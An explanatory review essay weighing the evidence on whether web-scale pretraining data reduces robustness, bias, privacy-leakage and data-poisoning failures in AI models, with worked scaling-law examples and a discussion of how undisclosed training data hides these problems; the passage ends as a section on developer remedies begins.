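# Does training on web-scale data reduce bias, robustness and privacy failures, and what does undisclosed training hide?

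## Web-scale pretraining and the failures in question

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a modern AI model. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and pretraining adjusts them using a huge, general collection of text or images. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many image models are trained to match pictures to the captions that appeared beside them on web pages. A web-scale corpus is a training collection of billions of images or trillions of words, gathered mostly by crawling the web.

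Earlier models, trained on smaller and narrower datasets, failed on unfamiliar inputs, worked better for some groups of people than for others, and sometimes revealed personal data. Some researchers expect web-scale data to reduce these failures because it is so large and varied. Others still find them in very large models. Outsiders have trouble deciding who is right, partly because developers rarely publish their training data or the decisions behind it.

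### From crawl to finished model

Many developers begin with the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and distributes them for free. Its archive for November 2026 alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Even at this stage, a developer may not disclose which archives it used, what its own crawlers or paid suppliers added, or when collection stopped.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the next step, filtering, in unusual detail for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawl archives. They filtered out spam and adult sites by web address, then documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves or contained no English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut the pool by two thirds, to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies,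 such as one article on several sites with different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed repeated boilerplate from within the documents, leaving 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, but one that keeps Chinese as well as English. The Olmo team also scored its documents with a quality classifier trained to distinguish forum explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so "quality" there means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. A developer that reports only that it filtered for quality discloses none of these choices. If its model handles a dialect badly, an outsider cannot tell whether the web had too little text in that dialect or a filter removed it.

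The training set still differs from the cleaned pool. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many very small models on different blends, and used their scores to choose the proportions. The chosen blend contained far more science and software than the web does. They also repeated good documents. In one illustration of the method, the lowest 40 percent is dropped and the top 5 percent appears seven times. A developer's statement that it removed duplicates is therefore not enough to establish how often a given page appeared in training. This matters for privacy because duplication can cause a model to memorize particular training examples, according to *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024).

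Some newer pretraining data includes synthetic text, which other models write. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its pretraining data. The team did not check most of them for correctness, reasoning that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. Much of the text came from Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose own training data are not public. Even a corpus that anyone can download may therefore contain text generated by models trained on undisclosed data.

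Pretraining then uses most of the computation. A developer may not disclose how long the run lasted, how many passes it made over each source, or what changed during training. For example, the data mixture for the largest K2-Horizon model changed about halfway through. Many developers now add midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. This phase typically uses more specialized data, such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, mixed with some of the general corpus.

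Post-training shapes the behaviour of the pretrained model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The scores may come from an automatic check or from a second model that has learned which answers human raters prefer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate pipeline, which trains a separate expert for each domain, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then teaches a single model to reproduce what the experts do. Developers may keep the example answers, the instructions to raters and the reward criteria private. Outsiders see only the finished model, and Chen and colleagues warn that later training may hide the effects of a biased corpus without removing them.

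An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training data may or may not be public. Developers of fully open models, such as the Olmo and K2-Horizon families, release the parameters, training data and training code. Chen and colleagues point out that the developers of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini did not release the training data. Training is opaque when the people who must judge a model cannot find out what data, filtering or procedure was used, so an open-weight model can be as opaque as a closed one.

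### How fast training sets have grown

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to train image classifiers, has about 1.3 million images in its standard version. Google's JFT-300M has 300 million, with noisier labels. LAION, a German nonprofit, then published sets of 400 million and later 5 billion image-and-caption pairs from the web. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 billion pairs at Google. That is more than 75,000 times the size of ImageNet, though a photograph with a web caption is hardly equivalent to one labelled by a person.

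Text datasets have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year and that the largest contain tens of trillions of words. Public crawl archives hold hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, but the usable part is much smaller. The Olmo web pool, for example, has 9.7 billion documents totaling about 8 trillion tokens.

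### The failures

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides the demands on large models into reliability and responsibility. A reliable model performs its functions accurately and consistently, including under difficult conditions. A responsible model respects fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Five failures to meet these demands matter here, and they differ enough that a larger corpus could reduce one and worsen another.

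Breakdown under distribution shift is the most general of these failures. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving vision system that learned from sunny scenes and may misjudge the same road at night or in the rain. Robustness, the ability to cope with such changes, is hard to measure in a model trained on a web-scale corpus, because the corpus may already contain the kind of image or text that is supposed to be new in the test. This overlap, called domain contamination, can make a model look more adaptable than it is.

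Deliberate attacks are a separate problem, because someone is searching for an input that makes the model fail. Li and colleagues note that a person could evade a face verification system by wearing glasses with a specially designed pattern. An attacker can also act earlier through data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data to give the model a particular fault. A crawl of the open web is exposed to this because it collects pages that anyone can write.

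A performance disparity is a difference in accuracy between groups of people, regions or languages. For example, a chatbot may give a worse answer to a question about a medical symptom when the question isn't in English. Chen and colleagues cite this problem in GPT-3.5, an earlier model from OpenAI.

Association bias is a tendency to link a group with a trait or role. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted Imagen, Google's image generator, for clipart of a manager talking to a secretary, and got managers who were men and secretaries who were women. They measure association bias by comparing the average probability a model gives a label for members of a group with the average for everyone else, then taking the largest gap over all groups and labels. If a model's average probability for "secretary" is 30 percent on photographs of women and 10 percent on photographs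 of men, and no other gap is wider, the bias is 0.2. They distinguish this from representation bias, a tendency to prefer one group's label for inputs that call for neither. Given a photograph of an empty street and the labels "man" and "woman", a model should favor neither, so consistently favoring "man" would be representation bias. A model can have either bias without the other. Both differ from a performance disparity, since a face recognition system may work equally well on women and men and still associate women with secretarial work.

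The last failure is leakage of memorized data. If an old web page gives a private person's name and home address, a model that memorized the page may supply the address to any stranger who types the name. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the person may not know that the page was in the training data.

### Four kinds of growth

"Scaling up" a model can mean four things, and the evidence on each failure depends on which one a study changed.

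The amount of data is the number of images or words, and its variety is the range of things they show. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most of its photographs of sea turtles have a blue, watery background, so it learns to rely on the blue. Another million photographs of turtles at sea would only reinforce this, while a few thousand of turtles on sand might correct it. More data can also add variety, since a larger random sample of the web includes more rare things. Telugu makes up less than 0.04 percent of the web, by the count of Wang and colleagues, and a sample ten times larger has about ten times as much Telugu, though its share stays the same. If the new material comes from elsewhere, the share falls, which is called dilution.

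Model size is the number of parameters. Computation is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and it rises with model size and with the number of examples processed, including repeated examples. A developer can therefore use more computation without adding new documents.

These quantities usually grow together. A company's new model tends to be larger than the last and trained on more data, with different filters and post-training, so if it is less biased, comparing the two does not show why. Careful studies hold some of these factors constant. Wang and colleagues trained models on random subsets of one corpus, using the same amount of computation for each, so the smaller subsets were repeated more often. Four of the K2-Horizon models, from 3.7 billion to about 36 billion parameters, share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Comparing them isolates the effect of the model, but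 not of model size alone, because one of the four has a different architecture and the amount of computation also varies.

Much of the optimism about scale rests on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to the amount of data, model size or computation. For data, the usual form is f(x) = αx⁻ᶜ + ε, where x is the amount of data and f(x) is the error. α and c describe how high the curve starts and how steeply it falls, and ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If c is 0.3, ten times the data halves the part of the error above ε. Optimists and pessimists about a particular failure disagree about whether most of it would shrink with more data or remain as part of ε. But a curve fitted to one mixture of data can't be used to predict the error for another, and ε may fall if the data becomes more varied.

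### The state of opinion in 2023

The survey that supplied the turtle example is also a good record of how the dispute stood soon after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and colleagues reviewed research on robustness, security, fairness and interpretability, then asked how far it applied to large pretrained models. They reported that some researchers hoped the variety and volume of training data might mitigate some of the old problems. They described the idea behind large models similarly, saying that increasing the parameters and the data together might eventually resolve many difficulties. This idea combines two of the four kinds of growth, in parameters and in data.

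They found little rigorous published work to support the claim that web-scale training reduces these failures. The few papers they cited reported much higher benchmark scores, in one case on datasets released after the model was trained, but acknowledged that the results still needed improvement. Against these, they cited a growing body of work on faults that persisted. General models did poorly on medical images and on medical, legal and financial text, though still better than the separate models that came before them. They also suspected that size might make fairness worse, because a developer who needs more data may accept lower quality.

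The survey reviewed the literature without making its own measurements, and a shortage of papers supporting a view is weak evidence against it when the models are only a few years old. The survey did not cover privacy. Liu and colleagues also cautioned that people may have come to regard large models as trustworthy partly because of post-training with human feedback, rather than because of the size of the corpus.

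Their warning about secrecy has held up better than their examples. They wrote that the models' complexity and the opacity of their training may make the remaining problems harder to address. Many of the remedies in their survey depend on identifying what is misleading in the data. Someone who can look through the photographs will notice that the turtles are all in the water, and can add photographs of turtles on land or make the model ignore the background. With only the finished classifier, that person would have to guess the cause from its mistakes, and could seldom afford to retrain a large model even after guessing correctly.

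## The case that more and more varied data shrink the failures

Optimists about web-scale data expect fewer mistakes like the turtle classifier's as training sets grow, because a large enough crawl already includes many images of sea turtles on sand. They usually make separate arguments about unfamiliar inputs, error rates and personal data, each of which depends on a different property of a large corpus.

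### Coverage

Models do worst on inputs unlike anything in their training data, so one remedy is to train on broader data, which leaves fewer such inputs. If the corpus includes roads at night and in the rain, a wet evening is no longer a distribution shift. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large general-purpose models, presents these models as a promising approach to robustness, except against misleading correlations and changes over time. A crawl can't include next year's web pages, and more photographs of turtles in water won't stop a model from using the water to identify turtles. The report also notes that a model will struggle with text about African Americans, for example, if developers exclude such text from its training data.

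For rare groups and languages, the argument is that a larger random sample contains more examples of them, even though their share stays the same. At the rate Wang and colleagues found in their image-and-caption pairs, a billion pairs would include about 10,000 in Māori, and 100 billion would include about a million.

A similar test used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. Models had to identify where each picture came from. A model trained on 10 billion pairs, repeated ten times, was right 35.9 percent of the time, and the same model trained on 100 billion pairs, each seen once, was right 41.7 percent. Both runs used the same amount of computation, so the improvement came from replacing repeats with new images.

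### The error curve

The statistical argument relies on the scaling law f(x) = αx⁻ᶜ + ε, where f(x) is the error and x is the amount of data. As x grows, the reducible error, αx⁻ᶜ, shrinks predictably towards zero, leaving only the irreducible error, ε.

Wang and colleagues fitted this curve to their largest model's errors on ImageNet. After 100 billion pairs the model got 24.9 percent of the photographs wrong, and the fit gave c = 0.52 and ε = 23.3 percent. If x is measured in units of 100 billion pairs, x is 1 here and α is the reducible error, 24.9 − 23.3 = 1.6 points. For a trillion pairs, x is 10. Since 10⁻⁰·⁵² is about 0.30, the predicted error is 1.6 × 0.30 + 23.3, or about 23.8 percent. For ten trillion pairs, the predicted error is about 23.4 percent.

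That is a small improvement for a hundredfold increase, so much depends on lowering the floor, which more varied data seems to do. On the Dollar Street location task, the same model had a fitted floor of 61.0 percent error when it trained on a billion pairs, 56.4 percent on 10 billion and 52.5 percent on 100 billion. By this extrapolation, training repeatedly on the same billion pairs would never bring the error below 61 percent.

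In a second example, from speech recognition, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, trained models of the same size on 11,250 to 180,000 hours of multilingual audio from the same mixture of sources. Performance on several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, soon levelled off. Adding another 180,000 hours from a different collection then greatly improved performance in those languages. This added both volume and variety, but volume alone had already stopped helping, so variety is the likelier cause.

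A falling average error doesn't guarantee that the gap between two groups will close, because each group's error can fall at a different rate. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) leave out the error floor and divide the worse-served group's error by the better-served group's, which gives G(F) = γF^Δβ. F is the amount of computation, γ is the initial disparity, and Δβ is the better-served group's rate of improvement minus the other group's. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative.

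Held and colleagues trained 255 language models, using 100 times as much computation for the largest as for the smallest. On one corpus, the smallest models predicted answers in the humanities about 29 percent worse than answers in science and mathematics, while the largest came within 5 percent. But some gaps between American English and other regional varieties grew for larger models, and the researchers conclude that scale is "not a universal equalizer".

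### Dilution

The privacy argument is that one person's record has less effect on a model trained on a larger corpus. *Hubble* (2025), a study using language models built for research on memorization, advises developers to dilute sensitive data by training on more text. Each time a model trains on a record, its parameters shift slightly towards reproducing that record, and training on everything else shifts them in other directions. A 200-token record that appears once makes up 2 billionths of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, but 0.4 billionths of a corpus of 500 billion.

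A larger corpus can help a model both learn a rare language, such as Māori, and forget a rare record if the number of Māori pages rises with the size of the crawl while the record still appears only once. These effects conflict if other sites copy the record, because a larger crawl will then pick up more copies. This is why *Hubble* recommends removing duplicates as well as dilution. It also reports that larger models memorize more, so a developer who increases the model and the corpus together may lose some of the benefit.

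### Early evidence from language models

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen models on seven datasets. They trained each model on one kind of text and tested it on another. For example, they trained some to recognize favorable film reviews using long amateur reviews, then tested them on short reviews by professional critics. The older models used either word counts or a fixed list of numbers for each word, which a small network combined. The newer ones were pretrained Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and included Google's BERT and a successor, RoBERTa.

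The newer models' scores usually fell much less when the text changed. In one task, models rated how similar two sentences were and were scored on how closely their ratings matched people's. When the sentences changed from picture captions to video captions, an older network's score fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa's went from 94.2 to 94.3. With the switch in film reviews, the same kind of older network lost 26 points and RoBERTa lost 3. But RoBERTa lost 16 points on the similarity task when the text changed from news headlines to another set of news sentences.

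The comparison changed the type of network and the pretraining task along with the data. The amount of data can't explain the result, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, which several of the older models used, was trained on about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the variety of the data and the pretraining task may each explain part of the difference.

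The paper's closest test of data compares RoBERTa with BERT Large, because a larger and more varied training corpus is one of the main differences between them. RoBERTa's accuracy usually held up better, but it was not clearly better at detecting inputs from outside its task. With the detection threshold set to catch 95 percent of those inputs, RoBERTa also flagged 43 percent of ordinary ones, compared with 30.5 percent for BERT Large. The two were about level on a measure that covers all thresholds. Larger versions of the same model did not lose less accuracy.

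In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models on partly noisy data and found that the pretrained Transformers were less robust than the older models. The advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues found may therefore depend on clean data for the task.

### Early evidence from images

Goyal, Duval and colleagues made a stronger case in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022). At Meta, they pretrained networks on a billion random public Instagram images from outside the European Union, without labels or filtering. A sample of the images came from 192 countries. They compared these networks with others pretrained on ImageNet, including some with the same design and size (693 million parameters).

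The table gives their results in percent. In the face test, a network retrieved the most similar face from a separate collection, and a match counted as correct if the two people had the same gender label. In the household test, a network had to identify the objects in Dollar Street photographs. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Pretraining | Parameters | Faces: women / men | Household objects: low / high income | ImageNet-A |
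|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 693 million | 67.5 / 91.8 | 48.3 / 77.9 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 693 million | 62.1 / 93.0 | not reported | 28.0 |
| Instagram, without labels | 693 million | 86.7 / 96.1 | 59.5 / 86.0 | 43.6 |
| Instagram, without labels | 10 billion | 93.9 / 95.8 | 59.7 / 86.6 | 52.7 |

Among the networks trained without labels, changing the training images cut the gap between women and men from 31 points to 9. Increasing the parameters then cut it to 2. In the household result, the accuracy gap between high-income and low-income homes shrank only from 29.6 to 26.5 percentage points, and the 10-billion-parameter network did not shrink it further. Goyal and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose by 23 percent for low-income homes and only 10 percent for high-income ones, but these are relative gains from very different starting points.

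The networks differed in many ways besides the number of training images. Instagram is full of people, while ImageNet concentrates on objects, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that this helped their networks represent people better. They did not report these tests for smaller samples of the Instagram images, so their results don't show how much the number of images contributed. They also cite earlier work in which a network with a billion parameters stopped improving after 32 million images. If that applies here, the 693-million-parameter network may have gained little from most of its billion images.

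Another comparison suggests that variety helps. Replacing standard ImageNet with a larger edition that has many more categories raised the score on ImageNet-A from 28.0 to 37.8. That is nearly two thirds of the gain from switching to Instagram, with far fewer than a billion images.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

Recent defenders make narrower claims. Wang and colleagues call 100 billion image-text pairs "vital for building truly inclusive multimodal systems", but they report little improvement on standard Western benchmarks and none in gender stereotypes. Chen, Tian and colleagues write that scaling helps mitigate bias in speech technology. Their main evidence is that increasing the model from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters reduced the average word error rate on the 50 languages with the least audio from 59 to 45 percent. This supports using larger models rather than more data.

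The broadest recent evidence that data reduce these failures comes from Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public models that match images with text, most of them relatives of CLIP, and measured each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. In one test, the models had to classify celebrities as blond or not, which they often get wrong for blond men. In a harder one, they had to classify cars as urban or country types after the researchers had pasted the cars into misleading scenes, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light.

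The rank correlation between training set size and worst-group accuracy was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. For the number of parameters, it was 0.48 for hair and 0.05 for cars. Models trained on more data tend to differ in other ways too, so these correlations can't establish that more data caused the higher accuracy.

Their averages for one family of unfiltered datasets suggest that the gains from more data have a limit. Worst-group accuracy on cars rose from 21 percent with 13 million pairs to 41 percent with 128 million and 62 percent with a billion, then stayed at 61 percent with 12.8 billion. On hair, going from a billion to 12.8 billion pairs still raised it from 53 to 82 percent. The models behind each average also differ, but the pattern is consistent with failures that stop shrinking sooner on one task than on another. Sarridis and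 colleagues give data selection as much weight as volume, and none of these recent defenders argues that volume alone is enough.

### What the view predicts

The three arguments lead to different predictions for different failures.

| Failure | Prediction as the corpus grows | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown under distribution shift | Losses shrink if the new data covers new conditions | Losses stay the same after the data covers those conditions |
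| Performance disparities | Gaps narrow, because groups with few examples have more left to gain | Gaps persist although the worse-served group has many more examples |
| Association and representation bias | Bias falls if the new data has a more balanced mix | Bias persists after the mix becomes balanced |
| Leakage of memorized data | A record that appears once becomes harder to recover | Such records remain as easy to recover |
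| Data poisoning | A fixed number of planted pages has less effect | The same number works in a corpus of any size |

The argument that more data reduces failures is weakest for stereotypes. If three quarters of the secretaries pictured on the web are women, a random sample ten times larger will have the same proportion, and a model that fits its data better may reproduce that proportion more faithfully. A proponent could answer that a better model relies more on the desk and telephone in a photograph and less on the person's sex. The error curve gives no reason to prefer either view.

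The view also gives little reason to expect a finished model to withstand attack. The curve describes average error, but an attacker searches for the rare inputs on which the model still fails, and some of these remain even when the average is very low.

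## The case that the failures persist at any scale

Critics of the optimistic view generally accept that average error falls as a corpus grows, but they are concerned with the error that remains. If the web is skewed, a larger crawl only copies the skew more exactly. If the available data contain less information about one group than another, more of the same data won't close the gap. A separate argument is that very large models can't be both accurate and secure.

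### A larger sample of the same web

If men write 70 percent of the posts on a forum, a random sample of 1,000 posts will usually put their share within 3 points of that figure, and a sample of 100,000 within 0.3 points. The larger sample describes the forum better, but it comes no closer to the general population, where men are about half. A model that learns to predict the forum's text picks up the forum's proportions in the same way.

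*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, which made it about as accurate as a random sample of ten people. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses at a time, missed by 4 points. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey reached only active users, and its organizers did not correct for education. People with no schooling beyond high school were less likely to have had the vaccine, and they made up 21 percent of the weighted sample but 39 percent of US adults.

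Bradley and colleagues split the error of such a survey into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population size, n is the number of respondents, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person responds. With roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the middle factor is about 32, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 16 points when σ is 0.5. The middle factor shrinks as n grows, but recruiting more people through the same channel doesn't reduce the error, because ρ rises enough to offset the change. If each new batch of respondents has the same excess of vaccinated people, the estimate stays just as wrong.

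The error was discovered because the government had its own count of doses, but image collections have no such count. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that nobody can estimate the size of a sampling bias from the sample alone, and that a billion images and a trillion are both tiny fractions of the images a system might have to process.

*Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) argues that even a very large web crawl is still a sample, because it falls far short of everything people say and write. People differ in their access to technology and in their power to protect their privacy and copyright, and platforms such as Facebook keep huge amounts of conversation out of crawlers' reach. The paper is responding to a reviewer's objection that web corpora are now so large that they are no longer samples.

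The sampling argument is strongest for failures in which a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, such as association bias. It is weaker for accuracy, which can depend more on the number of examples of a group than on the group's share of the data.

### Three parts of a gap between groups

On accuracy, critics can draw on *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), which divides each group's error into noise, bias and variance. The definitions use a thought experiment in which the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. The main prediction for a case is the one most of these models make. The optimal prediction is the best anyone could make from the information recorded about the case.

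- Noise is the error that even the optimal prediction makes, because the recorded information doesn't settle the answer.
- Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the optimal one, for example because the model is too simple to fit one group's pattern. This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with stereotypes.
- Variance is the error that arises when individual models depart from the main prediction, because each happened to learn from a different sample.

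Writing N, B and V for the average of each part within a group, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

More data from the same source reduces variance, which is how much models trained on different samples disagree. It doesn't reduce noise or fix a model that is too simple. If the model is flexible enough, its statistical bias also shrinks as the data grow, so noise is the firmer limit on how far error can fall. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can be expected to perform equally well for both unless it gets more information about each case or does worse than the optimal prediction for at least one group.

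They then give each group its own power law and its own floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's error is 10/√n plus a floor, where n is the number of training examples from that group. The floor is 5 percent for group A and 8 percent for group B, and A supplies 90 percent of the data. With a million examples in all, B has 100,000, so 10/√n is about 3.2 percent and B's total error is about 11.2 percent.

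| Training examples | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.1% | 11.2% | 5.1 points |
| 100 million | 5.1% | 8.3% | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

After the second row, more data can remove only another 0.2 points of the gap, although the rapid drop between the first two rows might lead a researcher to expect it to vanish. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the curve for what a model learns about one group from the other groups' data. That term would bring B's error down sooner, but the paper's curve still has a separate error floor for each group.

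In real data, gaps in error rates between groups may persist however large the training set is. Chen, Johansson and Sontag used census records on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40 percent when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. It was about 6 percentage points with most of the records in use, and a curve fitted to the results put it at 4 points for unlimited data. The model also mistook a larger share of men than women for high earners. That gap was about 8 points, the same as the fitted value for unlimited data, so more records would apparently not have reduced it.

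Among people in managerial jobs, the model still missed 41 percent of the high-earning women but 16 percent of the high-earning men, possibly because the recorded variables explain men's pay better. More detailed job categories might help, but recording the same variables for more people would not.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag concluded that collecting data is often a good way to reduce a gap without losing accuracy. In a third dataset, of book reviews, they estimated that collecting more data for the less represented author gender might remove the gap completely. But they set aside historical bias in the labels, and that omission matters for web data. If a bank's past loan decisions were unfair and a model learns to predict them perfectly, its error by this measure is zero.

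The decomposition assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, but a growing corpus often takes in new sources, which can raise a floor as well as lower it. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this with models that predict deaths in intensive care. A hospital that has used all its own records can add those of other hospitals, whose patients may differ. They found that this can reduce accuracy overall and for the worst-served group, because the harm from a poorer match can outweigh the benefit of a larger training set.

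### Who the web leaves out

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a huge crawl is not necessarily diverse, because the same kinds of people drop out at each step, from who gets online to what gets crawled. Young people and people in developed countries are more likely to have internet access. Some sites then drive users away. A researcher documented cases on Twitter in which people who had received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs. Crawlers also tend to miss sites that few others link to, such as the blogs where some older people write about ageism.

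Filtering removes more text. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used text collection, excludes every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but Bender and colleagues point out that it also removes pages written by and for LGBTQ people.

Bender and colleagues use OpenAI's early models to explain how a skew can survive a large increase in data. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. For the much larger GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier that favored pages resembling the GPT-2 collection, Wikipedia and books, so Reddit users' choices helped shape the larger corpus too. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers choose what to include, instead of collecting everything and then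 filtering it, and collect no more than they can document.

For this argument to hold at any scale, the losses have to fall on the same people at every step, and later growth has to come through the same channels. Both are plausible, but Bender and colleagues measured neither, and they did not train models on corpora of different sizes. The Reddit figures describe the people who chose the links, who may differ from those who wrote the linked pages. The claim that size doesn't guarantee diversity would also be true if larger crawls were usually more diverse, and the Dollar Street results of Wang and colleagues suggest that they sometimes are.

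Recent work on languages fits the argument better. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, found that the same languages tend to score highest and lowest whichever model is tested, and that the order follows how well the web represents each language. However, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that data may not be the main reason some groups gain less from scale than others. If so, gaps would remain even with a perfectly representative corpus.

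### Limits on privacy and security

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) make the most sweeping claim. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, they argue that a very large model can't be highly accurate while also protecting the people in its training data and resisting tampering. Each training step calculates how each person's data would change the model's parameters, then averages these changes. Secure training therefore seems at least as hard as securely averaging long lists of numbers, and statisticians have proved limits on how well that can be done.

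The standard for privacy is differential privacy, which requires that removing any one person's data barely changes the result. More exactly, the probability of any set of results with that person's data may be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Training usually achieves this by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise. If N people each contribute a vector of d numbers with length at most Δ, any private method has a worst-case squared error of at least roughly dΔ²/N², ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on ε and δ.

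El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d, which turns the bound into (d/N)². For a model with a trillion parameters and a billion contributors, (d/N)² is a million. Accuracy would require far more contributors than parameters. But for a model of fixed size, the bound falls as N rises, so more contributors help, as the dilution argument predicts. The problem persists when models grow as fast as their data or faster.

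A small example conveys the proof of the limit on data poisoning. Ten people each report a number between −1 and 1, and one of them is lying. Nine report −1 and one reports 1. If the one who reported 1 is the liar, the honest average is −1. If the liar is one of the nine, the honest average is −7/9, or about −0.78. The reports are the same in both cases, so any method of estimating the honest average must be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them. The unavoidable error is the same with a thousand people and a hundred liars.

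More data helps only if attackers' share of it falls, as it would if they could plant only a fixed number of pages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that the share will fall, noting that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

The argument depends on three assumptions: unvetted users supply the data, the model memorizes a great deal of it, and the users differ widely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that if everyone supplied plenty of data of the same kind, an honest majority would be enough to defeat poisoning. Their bounds show that bad cases exist, but not that the web is one. The step from averaging to training a large network is also partly an analogy. They cite a proof that planting bad data can do as much harm as corrupting the averages directly, but it covers linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a neural network.

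In their most alarming example, one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters. They calculate that the squared error then can't be kept below a million, which is a distance of 1,000. An honest contribution may be as long as a million, so the error is about a thousandth of that length. A shift that small may be harmless in most directions, but it could still do damage because the attacker chooses the direction.

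Someone attacking a trained model looks for its worst failures, and better average performance doesn't necessarily improve those. Developers also can't test a model on every possible request in advance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 percent of each day's Google searches are new.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained with differential privacy (ε of at most 2) on a mixture of 13 trillion tokens. Google prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had some. But it scored 11 percent on a trivia test, against 40 percent for a Gemma model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and Google compares its overall usefulness to that of models from about five years earlier.

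The guarantee is also narrower than the one El-Mhamdi and colleagues want, since it protects each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. Some documents could appear up to seven times. By the simplest calculation, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14 and the permitted ratio of probabilities from about 7 to more than a million, which is an upper limit on what could leak rather than a measured leak.

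Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found another drawback of private training. They fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that included recent AI topics, then had it write about those topics. Without privacy protection, 37.7 percent of its claims agreed with the articles. With ε at 8, 31.6 percent did, slightly below the 32.9 percent before fine-tuning. The private models made things up as well as leaving out what they had failed to learn. These results suggest that the trade-off holds at today's model sizes and with today's methods, though VaultGemma's developers expect to narrow the gap.

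### What developers can change

The main reply to all these arguments is that developers can filter and rebalance the corpus and post-train the model, so any minimum level of failure set by the raw web need not apply to the finished model.

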